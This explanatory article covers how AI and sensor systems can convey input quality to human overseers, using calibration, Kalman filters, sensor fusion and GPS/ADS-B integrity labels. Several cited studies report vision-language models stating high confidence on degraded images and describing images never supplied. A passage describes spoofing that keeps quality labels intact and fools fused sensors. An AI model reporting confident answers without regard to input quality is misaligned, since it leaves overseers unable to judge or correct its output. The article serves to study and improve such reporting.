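# How AI systems can report poor input quality to the people who oversee them

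## The problem: a confident answer built on bad data

Many AI systems attach a confidence to each answer, such as 0.9 or "very likely". The answer's quality depends on input quality, meaning how faithfully the data that reaches the system represents what it describes. A lens can be dirty, a document can be missing pages, or someone can tamper with a signal. The answer then tends to get worse while the confidence often stays the same, so the person who has to act on it gets no warning. Reporting input quality means describing the state of the data along with the answer. Sensor engineers have done this for decades, but it gets harder when neural networks and language models sit between the sensor and the person.

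### A harbour at night

A hypothetical harbour watch has three sources of data. Radar gives the range and bearing of anything that reflects its signal. Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which the International Maritime Organization requires on vessels above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. A night camera photographs whatever the radar picks up. A neural network classifier then assigns the vessel in each photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. A language model writes a short briefing from this label, the radar track and the AIS broadcast. A duty officer reads the briefing and decides whether to send out a launch.

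This is a decision chain, a sequence of components that each use the previous one's output, ending in a decision. A handoff is the point where one component passes its result to the next, or to a person. The officer is the overseer, the person who receives the output and can accept, question or override it. Researchers have already built pieces of such a chain. *VTS-LLM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a language-model agent for vessel traffic services that turns a controller's question into a database search for ships at risk. *AIS-LLM* (2025) presents a model that uses AIS data to describe traffic in plain language.

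Suppose the quay lights fail and the camera returns an almost black frame. The classifier has no category for "too dark", so it spreads its probability over the categories it does have, and "fishing vessel" gets 0.88. The software passes the label, and perhaps the number, to the language model, but nothing about the exposure. The language model writes, "Fishing vessel inbound, two miles north-east of the breakwater, no action needed." The officer can't tell from this message that the frame was almost black.

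Some small vision-language models remain confident even when an image is so degraded that they do no better than chance. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two open models of about two billion parameters four-option questions about photographs of food. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL, fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what guessing would achieve. The confidence it wrote next to its answers still averaged 0.87. That test used only 100 images per condition, but Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, found much the same in five small models tested on up to 1,000 images in simulated fog. At a visibility of about two metres, all five models' accuracy was about chance, but four still had an average internal confidence (the probability a model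 computes for its own output) of between 0.68 and 0.84.

Sometimes a model receives no image at all. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions about images that were never supplied. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations. So size alone did not solve the problem. In the harbour, a failed upload could lead to a briefing about a vessel that nobody photographed.

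A false position can also reach the officer through spoofing, in which someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the genuine ones. The ship's receiver computes a wrong position from them, and the navigation system passes it to the AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to everyone nearby. A tanker entering the channel now appears to be at anchor five miles out, while radar shows an echo in the channel with no matching broadcast. A language model that has to reconcile the two may well report that the tanker is at anchor and that an unidentified small craft is in the channel.

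Spoofing like that in the example does happen. Georgia Tech (2026) recounts that in May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia began showing positions far from its true location while crossing the Red Sea, then ran aground and stayed there for more than five weeks. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 persistent hotspots of implausible movement in the broadcasts of over 367,000 vessels from the winter before the grounding. At least 22 of the hotspots showed strong evidence of spoofing.

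### Noise, shift and manipulation

The black frame and the false position are both bad inputs, but they leave very different evidence behind.

Noise is random error in an input. For example, the radar range to a moored buoy varies slightly from sweep to sweep, and a satellite fix wanders, typically by metres, when signals bounce off nearby surfaces. A system can estimate the size of the error from the scatter in repeated measurements, and the instrument's test results give a typical size even for a single reading, so noise is the easiest of the three kinds of bad input to report.

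Shift means inputs unlike those that developers used to build the model, such as snowstorm pictures given to a classifier trained on summer photographs. Repeating the measurement does not help detect shift, because ten frames of the same snow-covered trawler can all produce the same wrong label. The new images differ from the old ones in brightness, contrast or something less obvious. To detect that difference, a system needs a description of the old images and a routine that compares new images with it. Real cases often mix noise with shift. Ferdous's darkest pictures, for example, were both grainier and far dimmer than an ordinary photograph.

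Manipulation means that someone altered the input on purpose, and the attacker has some control over what evidence remains. Jamming a satellite receiver makes it stop working, which the crew will notice. Raymaker and colleagues point out that a spoofed receiver still appears to work but gives false coordinates. The scatter and format of the data can look normal. The remaining evidence may be a contradiction with physics or another sensor. Raymaker and colleagues looked for ships on land, speeds above 60 knots and positions more than 5 km from the predicted track, and then for areas where many ships showed such faults at once. A false track that stayed at sea and moved at a believable speed would pass those checks.

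Comparing sensors helps up to a point. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested a maritime system that combines camera, radar and AIS, and they argue that a model's confidence reveals little about attacks. They also found that an attacker could fool a basic version of such a system by pairing false AIS messages with a small real object, such as a buoy, for the radar and camera to detect, so that the sensors agreed but were wrong.

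### Where the uncertainty comes from

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from an event's inherent randomness, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from a lack of knowledge. The scatter of the radar is aleatoric. The classifier's trouble with a type of vessel absent from its training data is epistemic, and more training photographs would reduce it. A probability of 0.5 can come from either source, and the remedies differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the growing need for this distinction to practical uses with safety requirements.

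The uncertainty about the black frame is hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. It looks aleatoric because the pixels hold almost no information about the ship, so more training photographs would not help. But it also looks epistemic, because a searchlight would resolve it in seconds. The classification depends on what knowledge one counts as obtainable. Published definitions also disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), a position paper, describes cases that some schools treat as maximal epistemic uncertainty and others as nearly minimal.

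*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that two words are too few for all the quantities researchers want to name. It instead defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action, given current beliefs. If the task is to estimate a position and the loss is the squared error, this uncertainty is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The definition suits the harbour case, because the officer cares about the vessel's type only as far as it affects the decision to send the launch. It also shows a limit of any uncertainty computed from a model's beliefs, which is that the beliefs may not match reality. A system that accepts the spoofed position can be wrong about the tanker and still report very little uncertainty.

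For someone who has to build the watch, a split by source is more practical. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes one that Kläs and Vollmer had proposed the same year, with three layers:

- **Model fit** covers the errors that a model makes even on good data of the intended kind. If the harbour classifier mislabels 3 of every 100 clear photographs in testing, that 3% is the starting level.
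- **Input quality** (Kläs and Vollmer call it data quality) covers the additional errors that come from poor conditions, such as darkness, low resolution or bad focus.
- **Scope compliance** concerns whether the model is at work in the setting for which its developers built and tested it. Kläs's example is a recogniser of German traffic signs on American roads. A model can also fall out of scope without going anywhere: in 2017 Germany introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 signs.

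Model fit, input quality and scope each need their own measurement. Ordinary testing measures model fit. Input quality requires tests on degraded data and a way to measure the degradation while the system runs. For scope, somebody has to write down the limits of the intended use and monitor whether the system stays within them.

Kläs also explains why the second layer is hard to detect from the model's own output. Knowing that an image has low resolution doesn't help identify the object in it, so training often removes that information, even though estimating uncertainty depends on it. One response is to estimate the error rate outside the model, as "uncertainty wrappers" do. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) sets out to refine these wrappers.

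Noise falls mostly under input quality. Shift can fall under input quality or scope, depending on whether the developers meant the model to handle snow. Manipulation has no layer of its own, which is a problem because a spoofed position can look like a high-quality input well inside the intended scope.

### Calibration and ranking

Someone has to check whether the reported confidence is reliable, whatever the source of the uncertainty. There are two tests for this, and a system can pass one and fail the other.

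For example, the classifier might label vessels in ten photographs from a clear night, nine correctly and one wrongly, with 90% confidence in every label. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. Here 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right, so the calibration is perfect. But if the officer has time to double-check only one label, the confidence is useless for finding the mistake, because it is the same for all ten. The confidence lacks ranking, also called discrimination, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

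The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Following the recipe in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

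All ten photographs fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.9 and confidence 0.9, so the ECE is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this happens whenever a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

Ranking has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Nine right answers and one wrong one make nine such pairs. The two answers in each pair have the same confidence, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 9 = 0.5, the same as guessing. If the wrong answer had scored below seven of the right ones and above the other two, the AUROC would have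 been 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78.

The opposite failure is also possible. If the nine correct labels have 65% confidence and the wrong one has 55%, the AUROC is 1, and an officer who checks the least confident label first finds the error at once. But the ECE is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.37, which is terrible. Which failure matters more depends on the use. Ranking is enough for choosing which labels to check, but weighing the cost of a launch against the chance of a smuggler requires confidence scores that match how often the labels are correct.

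Both measures also depend on which cases are tested, which makes them misleading when input quality varies. If we add ten photographs from a dark night and the classifier gets two of them right, it is right on 11 of the twenty, or 55%. A constant confidence of 55% would again have an ECE of zero, despite being much too low for the clear night and far too high for the dark one. A classifier can therefore do well on a test that pools good and bad conditions even if its confidence doesn't vary with the conditions.

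Ferdous's results show the same effect. In the darkest condition, the ECE of Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was 0.65, the difference between its confidence (0.87) and its accuracy (0.22). Its confidence had hardly changed, but its accuracy had fallen. On clean images the ECE was low, and stated and internal confidence were indistinguishable on a plot of confidence against accuracy, although their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92. Those AUROCs depend on a single wrong answer, because the model was 99% accurate on 100 images. Strong glare caused about thirteen errors, so it gives a better comparison. The gap there was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for internal confidence.

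### What the harbour needs to know

Before relying on such a chain, the harbour authority would want answers to four questions. Can anyone compute a confidence that falls by the right amount when the frame darkens or the radar scatter grows? Do the classifier and the language model pass that confidence on, or is it lost at a handoff, as easily happens when one component summarises another's output in prose? Can an adversary who controls one input keep the confidence high, or push it down so often that the officer stops paying attention? And does an officer with a minute to decide make better decisions with the number than without it?

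## How sensor fusion weighs measurements by their quality

Sensor fusion combines several measurements of the same thing into one estimate. Engineers assign each measurement a variance, give less certain measurements less weight, and compute a variance for the result. This is already a well-tested way to compute a confidence that falls when inputs get worse. It depends on accurate input variances, and much of the engineering deals with cases where they are wrong.

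### From instrument error to position error

A radar measures a range and a bearing, and software computes the ship's position from them, so somebody also has to convert the errors. JCGM (2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, gives the standard rule in its *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, usually shortened to GUM. If a result y is a function f of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and the errors in the inputs are independent, then

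u²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² × u²(xᵢ)

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of an input, the standard deviation of its error. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, called the sensitivity coefficient, is how much y changes per unit change in that input.

A ship's northward distance from a radar is its range times the cosine of its bearing. For example, a ship might be two nautical miles (3,700 m) north-east of the radar, with a standard uncertainty of 3 m in range and 0.1° (0.00175 radians) in bearing. The sensitivity to range is cos 45°, or 0.71, so the range contributes about 4.5 m² to the variance. The sensitivity to bearing is the range times sin 45°, or about 2,600 m per radian, so the bearing contributes about 21 m². The total variance is roughly 25 m², which gives a standard uncertainty of 5 m. The bearing's contribution grows with the square of the range, so the same radar gives less certain positions for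 distant ships.

JCGM treats an input uncertainty taken from a manufacturer's specification or a calibration certificate as no less legitimate than one computed from repeated readings, partly because a small set of readings gives an unreliable estimate. With ten readings, the estimated standard deviation has a relative uncertainty of 24%. But a specification describes the radar at the time of testing, and salt spray may have degraded the antenna since then.

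The formula also replaces f with a straight line near the measured values, so a strongly curved function needs extra terms.

### Weighting by inverse variance

Software can usually combine the radar's estimate with a second one, by using the ship's known speed a few seconds ago to predict where it should be now. If this prediction has a variance of 100 m² and the radar position has a variance of 25 m², then by the GUM formula a plain average of the two has a variance of 100/4 + 25/4, or about 31 m², which is worse than the radar alone.

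The weights that give the smallest variance are proportional to one over each variance:

x = Σ (xᵢ/σᵢ²) ÷ Σ (1/σᵢ²), with variance 1 ÷ Σ (1/σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is one of the estimates and σᵢ² is its variance. The prediction now gets a weight of 0.2 and the radar 0.8, and the variance of the result is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 20 m². Engineers call the inverse of the variance the precision or information, and for independent sources it simply adds up. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, works through a similar case in which a prior position good to 2 m and a satellite fix good to 1 m combine to 0.89 m. Even a poor source improves the result a little, as long as its stated variance is correct.

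### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter repeats this weighting every time a measurement arrives, for several quantities at once. It stores an estimate x, which is a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and a covariance matrix P. The diagonal of P holds the variance of each quantity, and the other entries record how the errors vary together. For example, if the estimated speed is too high, the predicted position will tend to be too far ahead.

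Each cycle starts with a prediction:

- x₀ = F x. The matrix F contains the motion model, for instance "new position = old position + velocity × time".
- P₀ = F P Fᵀ + Q. The old uncertainty carries over, and Q (the process noise) adds to it because ships turn and change speed. The superscript T means that rows and columns swap places.

Then a measurement z arrives with noise covariance R, and the filter updates the prediction. In notation close to that of Piché (2014), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, the steps are:

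1. ν = z − H x₀. This is the innovation, the difference between the measurement and what the filter predicted it would be. The matrix H converts the estimate into the quantity that the sensor measures.
2. S = H P₀ Hᵀ + R. This is how much the innovation should vary, given the uncertainty of both the prediction and the sensor.
3. K = P₀ Hᵀ S⁻¹. This is the gain, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.
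4. x₁ = x₀ + K ν. This is the updated estimate.
5. P₁ = (I − K H) P₀. This is the updated covariance, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

When the sensor directly measures a single quantity, H is 1 and the matrices are ordinary numbers. For the ship, P₀ is 100 m² and R is 25 m², so S is 125 m², the gain is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, and the reported variance is (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20 m². As before, the measurement has a weight of 0.8 and the prediction 0.2, so if the prediction was 1,000 m and the radar measured 1,010 m, the estimate moves to 1,008 m.

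The measured value z appears in step 4 but not in step 5. In this basic filter, the reported variance depends only on the settings F, Q, H and R and on the starting uncertainty, so even an implausible reading cannot change it.

Suppose the radar has degraded and its true variance is now 400 m², but R is still set to 25 m². The gain stays at 0.8 and the filter still reports an error variance of 20 m². The true error variance is 0.2² × 100 + 0.8² × 400 = 260 m². The officer sees a position reported as accurate to about 4.5 m when the typical error is 16 m. Switching the radar off would have been better, since the prediction alone had a variance of 100 m².

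If somebody sets R to 400 m², the gain falls to 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 and the filter correctly reports lower confidence, with a variance of 80 m². The degraded radar still improves the estimate a little.

### Catching an error in the settings

The innovations give the mistake away. With the radar degraded, their true variance is 100 + 400 = 500 m², while the filter computes S = 125 m². Engineers measure the mismatch with the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

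NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν, which for a single quantity is ν² ÷ S

When the settings are right and the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), NIS follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. Its average equals the number of quantities measured, which is 1 here. With the degraded radar, the average is 500 ÷ 125 = 4. It would be even higher in a filter that keeps running, because errors in one update carry over into the next prediction.

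A single reading is weak evidence, because the degraded radar's NIS would exceed the upper limit of the two-sided 95% test (5.02 for one measured quantity) only about a quarter of the time. Piché found much the same in a simulated tracking problem in which the true measurement noise variance was ten times the assumed one. The test flagged 27% of single readings as too large. When Piché summed NIS over five consecutive readings, as the tracking specialist Yaakov Bar-Shalom and colleagues recommend, the rate rose to 66%. With five independent measurements at every step it reached 95%, so in this case adding sensors helped more than waiting. The test was much worse at detecting overestimated noise. When the true noise was a tenth of the assumed noise, it flagged only 14% of the five-reading sums as too small.

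Many systems also use NIS as a gate that discards individual outliers. For example, the positioning filter in *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) drops any reading whose NIS is above the 99th percentile of the chi-square distribution. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026) contrasts this gating with its own method, which averages NIS over a window to tune the noise settings of a filter for an eel-like soft robot.

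The two uses can interfere with each other. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that NIS follows the chi-square distribution only if no selection has taken place. In the harbour, a 99% gate would discard about a fifth of the degraded radar's readings, and the average over the rest would be about 1.8 instead of 4, so engineers who want to monitor the radar should compute the average before gating.

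### Testing against known truth

NIS measures how surprising the readings are, which is not the same as how wrong the estimate is. To measure the latter, engineers need the true position. The harbour could get it by tracking a pilot boat that carries a survey-grade receiver. They then compute the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES:

NEES = eᵀ P₁⁻¹ e

where e is the difference between the estimate and the truth. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) calls an estimator consistent if its errors average zero and have the covariance that it reports. NEES then averages the number of estimated quantities. For the degraded radar with the old setting, it averages 260 ÷ 20 = 13 instead of 1.

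NIS and NEES can give opposite results for the same filter. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) describes a simulated filter that tracks a drone from reflected mobile-phone signals. The filter was badly overconfident, with an average NEES of 23.29 against an expected 4. But its NIS averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, which on its own would suggest that the filter was too cautious.

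This happened partly because the range measurements had a nearly constant error of about −8 m, with a spread of only 2.3 m. The readings were consistent with one another, so the innovations stayed small while the reported variance shrank with each reading. Gurung and colleagues also blame the filter's simplified model of the drone's motion and height. No value of R would have fixed both statistics, because raising R lowers NEES but also lowers NIS even further. An engineer who saw only NIS would probably have lowered R and made the overconfidence worse.

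This is a serious limitation for the harbour, where nobody knows the true position of most ships. NIS can detect that a radar has become noisy, but it can easily miss that someone has remounted it half a degree off.

### Raising the assumed noise

When the average NIS is too high, engineers usually increase the assumed noise until the average returns to its expected value. The same kind of test can also help them choose a filter's settings before it goes into service. *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic*, a NASA paper, describes such tuning for the Aqua and Aura satellites.

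A high NIS doesn't identify which setting is wrong, though. When its consistency test fails high, the orbit-determination software from Nyx Space logs a warning that the filter is overconfident, and the warning lists several possible causes: P, R or Q may be too small, or one of the models may be biased. The choice matters a great deal. In the harbour, three different corrections all bring the average NIS back to 1:

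| What the engineer raises | Assumed prediction variance | Assumed radar variance | Gain | Reported variance | True error variance | Average NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 m² | 25 m² | 0.8 | 20 m² | 260 m² | 4 |
| Radar noise only | 100 m² | 400 m² | 0.2 | 80 m² | 80 m² | 1 |
| Both, by a factor of four | 400 m² | 100 m² | 0.8 | 80 m² | 260 m² | 1 |
| Prediction noise only | 475 m² | 25 m² | 0.95 | 24 m² | 361 m² | 1 |

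The filter gives a correct report only if the assumed radar noise (R) is raised. Raising the prediction noise (Q) makes the filter follow the bad radar even more closely, although it seems reasonable if the ship may be manoeuvring. Scaling both by the same factor leaves the gain unchanged. *Mobility-Aware Localization* does this, with a factor between 0.5 and 2, whenever the average NIS drifts. That suits a system in which both kinds of noise change together, but it wouldn't correct the harbour's estimate.

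To find out which setting is at fault, harbour staff can point the radar at a fixed object whose position is known, such as a beacon on the breakwater. There is no motion to predict, so the scatter of the readings gives R directly.

### Counting one source twice

Every calculation so far has assumed that the sources' errors are independent. Suppose the harbour sends its radar track to a regional traffic centre, which relays it back under another name. The fusion software now has two reports of the same position, each with a variance of 25 m². If it combines them as if they were independent, it calculates a variance of 1 ÷ (1/25 + 1/25) = 12.5 m², although nobody has measured anything new. The same problem arises when two parties repeatedly fuse each other's estimates and send back the result. The calculated variance halves every time, and after five rounds 25 m² has become 0.8 m².

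The GUM has a longer formula for inputs whose errors are related:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the sensitivity coefficient, the second sum covers every pair of inputs, and r is the correlation between their errors, from −1 to 1. For the average of two reports, each with a variance of 25 m², this gives 12.5 × (1 + r) m², which is 12.5 m² when the reports are independent and 25 m² when one is a copy of the other. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors that a laboratory has calibrated against the same standard and connected in series. The correct uncertainty of the total resistance is 1 ohm, but the formula for independent errors gives 0.32 ohms.

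In practice the correlation is often unknown. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists decentralised networks and the reuse of old maps among the typical cases. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes vehicles and ground stations that exchange so many processed estimates that tracking which sensor supplied what quickly becomes impossible.

Covariance intersection is a way of fusing estimates without knowing the correlation. For estimates a and b with covariance matrices A and B, the fused estimate c and its covariance C are

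C⁻¹ = ω A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) B⁻¹

c = C (ω A⁻¹ a + (1 − ω) B⁻¹ b)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software chooses it to make C small, for example by minimising the sum of C's diagonal entries. Without the weights ω and 1 − ω, this would be ordinary inverse-variance fusion. Because the weights add to 1, two reports that each have a variance of 25 m² give a fused variance of 25 m² for any ω.

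Forsling and colleagues explain that covariance intersection guarantees C won't understate the error of the result, whatever the correlation, as long as neither A nor B understates the error of its own estimate. But if both copies come from the filter that reports 20 m² when the true value is 260 m², covariance intersection also returns 20 m².

Covariance intersection loses precision when the sources are independent. Combining two independent radar measurements with variances of 25 m² each should give a variance of 12.5 m², but covariance intersection gives 25 m². For a single quantity, it keeps the estimate with the lower variance, so combining the prediction at 100 m² with the radar measurement at 25 m² would give 25 m² instead of 20 m².

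Covariance intersection does better when the sources are good at different things. Suppose one radar has a variance of 25 m² northwards and 400 m² eastwards, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 47 m² in both directions. If the radars are independent, ordinary fusion would correctly give half that, but 47 m² is still far better than the 400 m² each radar has in its weaker direction. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist.

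For the harbour, recording where each report came from would be better, because the software could then drop the relayed track.

### What the guarantees assume

These methods require the size of the errors to be known, and the usual chi-square limits also require the errors to be Gaussian. Radar reflections from waves can produce occasional large errors that a Gaussian model treats as nearly impossible. Curvature in the measurement function can have a similar effect. Piché notes that a change in how nonlinear the problem is may look like a wrong noise setting.

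The errors must also be independent over time. Averaging 25 sweeps of a moored buoy reduces a variance of 25 m² to 1 m² if each sweep's error is independent, but leaves it at 25 m² if the error is the same every time. Most real errors fall between these two cases. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) applies an innovation test to cable deformation. Where disturbances are non-Gaussian or correlated in time, it recommends setting the alarm threshold from recorded data, or transforming the signal first, rather than relying on the chi-square value alone. The harbour could set its threshold from a month of innovations recorded on nights when the radar was known to be working properly.

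Finally, the tests need a prediction to compare each reading with, and the variance of that prediction. Physics provides a prediction for a ship's position. Redundant measurements can also provide one, as in GPS integrity monitoring, where a receiver checks its satellite signals against one another. But nothing comparable predicts each pixel of the night camera's next photograph, so a neural network's label needs extra work before a filter can use it.

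### When a sensor is simply wrong

A variance describes ordinary error. JCGM explicitly excludes mistakes, such as a wrongly recorded reading, from what a measure of uncertainty should cover. Such a measure also isn't meant to cover a spoofed AIS position or a sensor that sends random numbers.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, which Richard Brooks and S. Sitharama Iyengar published in 1996, is for networks in which some sensors may be faulty. It replaces variances with intervals. Every sensor reports a range of values that should contain the truth, and the designer assumes that at most τ of the N sensors are faulty, with τ less than a third of N. Each processor in the network then does the following:

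1. It collects the intervals from all the other processors.
2. It divides the line into regions according to how many intervals overlap there.
3. It discards every region that fewer than N − τ intervals cover.
4. It averages the midpoints of the remaining regions, weighting each by its number of overlapping intervals. This is the estimate.
5. It reports the span from the lowest to the highest remaining point as the new interval.

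Suppose the harbour adds a second radar and a laser rangefinder, so that N is 4 and τ can be 1. The radars measure a tanker's distance as 995–1,015 m and 1,000–1,020 m, and the laser measures it as 1,005–1,025 m. The tanker's spoofed AIS position is five nautical miles away, about 9,260 m. An equally weighted average would be about 3,070 m, where there is no ship. Brooks–Iyengar keeps only the region that at least three intervals cover, 1,005–1,015 m, and returns 1,010 m.

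A subtler fault does limited damage. If the false AIS interval is 1,012–1,032 m, it overlaps with the correct ones. The officer then gets a slightly less accurate estimate, about 1,013 m, with a wider interval of 1,005–1,020 m.

The algorithm needs several sensors that measure the same quantity, and the healthy ones must report intervals that contain the true value. It is also as vulnerable to copied data as ordinary fusion is. If three of the four feeds repeat the same spoofed AIS broadcast, their three intervals overlap, which is enough for the algorithm to accept the false position and discard the radar.

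## Quality labels that travel with the data, and how GPS spoofing defeats them

A variance computed inside one system helps a distant user only if it travels with the measurement. A quality label is a field that accompanies a piece of data and describes how accurate or trustworthy the data is. Aviation uses such labels on a very large scale. Airliners broadcast their GPS position about twice a second over ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), the aircraft counterpart of AIS, and include grades for the position's quality. The grades work well when GPS reception gets worse, but much less well when someone fakes the signal.

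### How a GPS receiver checks itself

A GPS receiver measures its distance to several satellites from the travel time of their signals. It solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. With exactly four, it can find a position that fits all the measurements even if one is badly wrong. A fifth satellite lets the receiver check for errors, because a faulty measurement will usually make the five distances inconsistent with any single position. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

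With five satellites, a receiver can detect a fault but can't tell which satellite caused it, because the signals from any four are consistent with some position. According to *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025), a receiver needs at least six satellites to identify the faulty one and exclude it. If one of six is faulty, the receiver tests each group of five and finds that only the group without the faulty satellite gives a consistent position.

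Some faults are too small to fail the test, so the receiver also computes a horizontal protection level, a radius around the reported position that should contain the true position even if such a fault is present. For each satellite, it calculates how large an error could pass the test and how far that error would shift the position. The largest shift sets the protection level. For example, if the worst-placed satellite could be wrong by 100 m without failing the test, and each metre of its error shifts the position by 3 m, the protection level is 300 m.

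According to *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares* (2025), the inputs to this calculation include the measurement noise, the satellites' geometry and the permitted rate of false alerts. The standard version doesn't use the measured distances, just as a basic Kalman filter doesn't use a reading's value to calculate the variance it reports. The protection level also assumes a particular kind of fault, usually one bad satellite among good ones.

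### From protection level to NIC and NACp

An ADS-B message has little room, so the transponder converts the protection level to a whole number from 0 to 11, the Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), where higher is better. *What has been learned recently about GNSS RF jamming and spoofing events*, by Liu, Lo and colleagues, gives the radius for NIC 7 as 370.4 m. A circle of that radius should contain the true position with a probability of 99.999%. The transponder therefore reports the 300 m in the example as NIC 7. NIC 0 means the radius is unknown or more than 20 nautical miles.

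A second grade, the Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp), describes ordinary error. It comes from the radius that contains the true position 95% of the time, assuming that nothing is faulty. Pleninger, Topkova and Steiner (2024), in *GNSS interference detection*, give the formula as

radius = 2 × HDOP × σ

where σ is the typical error of one distance measurement and HDOP (horizontal dilution of precision) is the factor by which the satellites' geometry magnifies it. With σ at 6 m and HDOP at 1.5, the radius is 18 m, which falls in NACp 9 (under 30 m). The same position can thus have an expected error of under 18 m and a guaranteed limit of only 300 m. The guarantee is so much looser because it allows for a fault that RAIM missed.

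US rules require aircraft to maintain a NIC of at least 7 in normal operation. Software at a control centre typically compares each report's grades with the minimum for the service it supports, such as keeping aircraft a set distance apart. If a report's grades are too low, the software can discard it or mark the track as degraded, and controllers then use radar where they have it, or space aircraft further apart. This is sensible because a controller with thirty aircraft on the screen has no time to interpret thirty radii. But a false position with good grades passes the check and looks like any other on the screen.

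### Jamming lowers the label

Satellite signals are extremely weak by the time they reach an aircraft, and a jammer drowns them in noise. The receiver then loses satellites and the redundancy that RAIM depends on. *Locating GNSS Interference Sources* tested three commercial receivers with real GPS signals and an artificial jammer. NIC was typically between 1 and 6 when exactly five satellites remained in use, and 0 with four or fewer.

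Felux and colleagues report the same thing in flight, where NIC often drops from above 6 to 0 under jamming. To map jamming, they compare the number of flights with a NIC below 4 to the number with a NIC above 6 for each area and hour.

The label can even show interference before pilots report it. In January 2022 an unauthorised transmitter disrupted GPS around Denver for about 33 hours. In *GNSS Interference Detection and Localization using ADS-B Data* (2025), Liu, Lo and colleagues put the first low NIC value at 20:58 UTC and the first pilot reports at 22:25, almost an hour and a half later.

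A low NIC doesn't always mean jamming. Liu and colleagues show one aircraft that broadcast NIC 0 for an entire flight because its equipment was outdated or faulty, and military aircraft whose hard manoeuvres briefly lowered their NIC. The cause hardly matters to a controller, because the position is doubtful either way. Someone looking for a jammer has to filter out these cases and look for several aircraft whose NIC drops in the same place at the same time.

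### What NIC does under spoofing

A spoofer imitates the whole set of satellites. Simon Innocent of Honeywell, quoted by the US business aviation association NBAA, describes the counterfeit signals as a consistent set. RAIM checks for disagreement between satellites, and there may be none because the counterfeit distances all fit the same wrong position. If the fake signals also imitate enough satellites in a good arrangement, the protection level is small and NIC is high.

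Recorded cases are more mixed than the theory. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) describes an aircraft on final approach to Lima in August 2024 whose reported position twice shifted sideways and lined up with a parallel runway. The position made no large jump, and its integrity did not drop as it does under jamming. A believable error of a few hundred metres or more, close to the ground and with the label intact, is about the worst combination possible.

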